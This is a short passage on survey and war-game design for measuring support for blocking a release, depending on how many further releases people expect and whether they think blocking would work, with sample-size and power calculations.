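A good experiment would need to vary both how many further releases people expect and whether they think blocking the first would prevent the rest. People who expect a chain of releases may want more control if they think it would work, or less if they think it wouldn't. Suppose 50% of people support blocking a release when they expect no others to follow. When told to expect five more, 65% support blocking if they also read that it would prevent those releases, and 35% if they read that substitutes would appear anyway. A survey that varied only the number of expected releases would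 find 50% support in both groups if half the respondents assumed blocking would work and half assumed it wouldn't. That result would wrongly suggest that expecting more releases made no difference.

Testing both at once takes more people. With support near 50%, a simple comparison needs two groups of about 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 10-point difference between two such effects, researchers would need four groups of about 780, or just over 3,100 people. That is feasible for a survey of the public, but not for one of officials. A war game with 40 former officials, half of them told to expect a chain of releases, would reliably detect only a difference of about 44 points.
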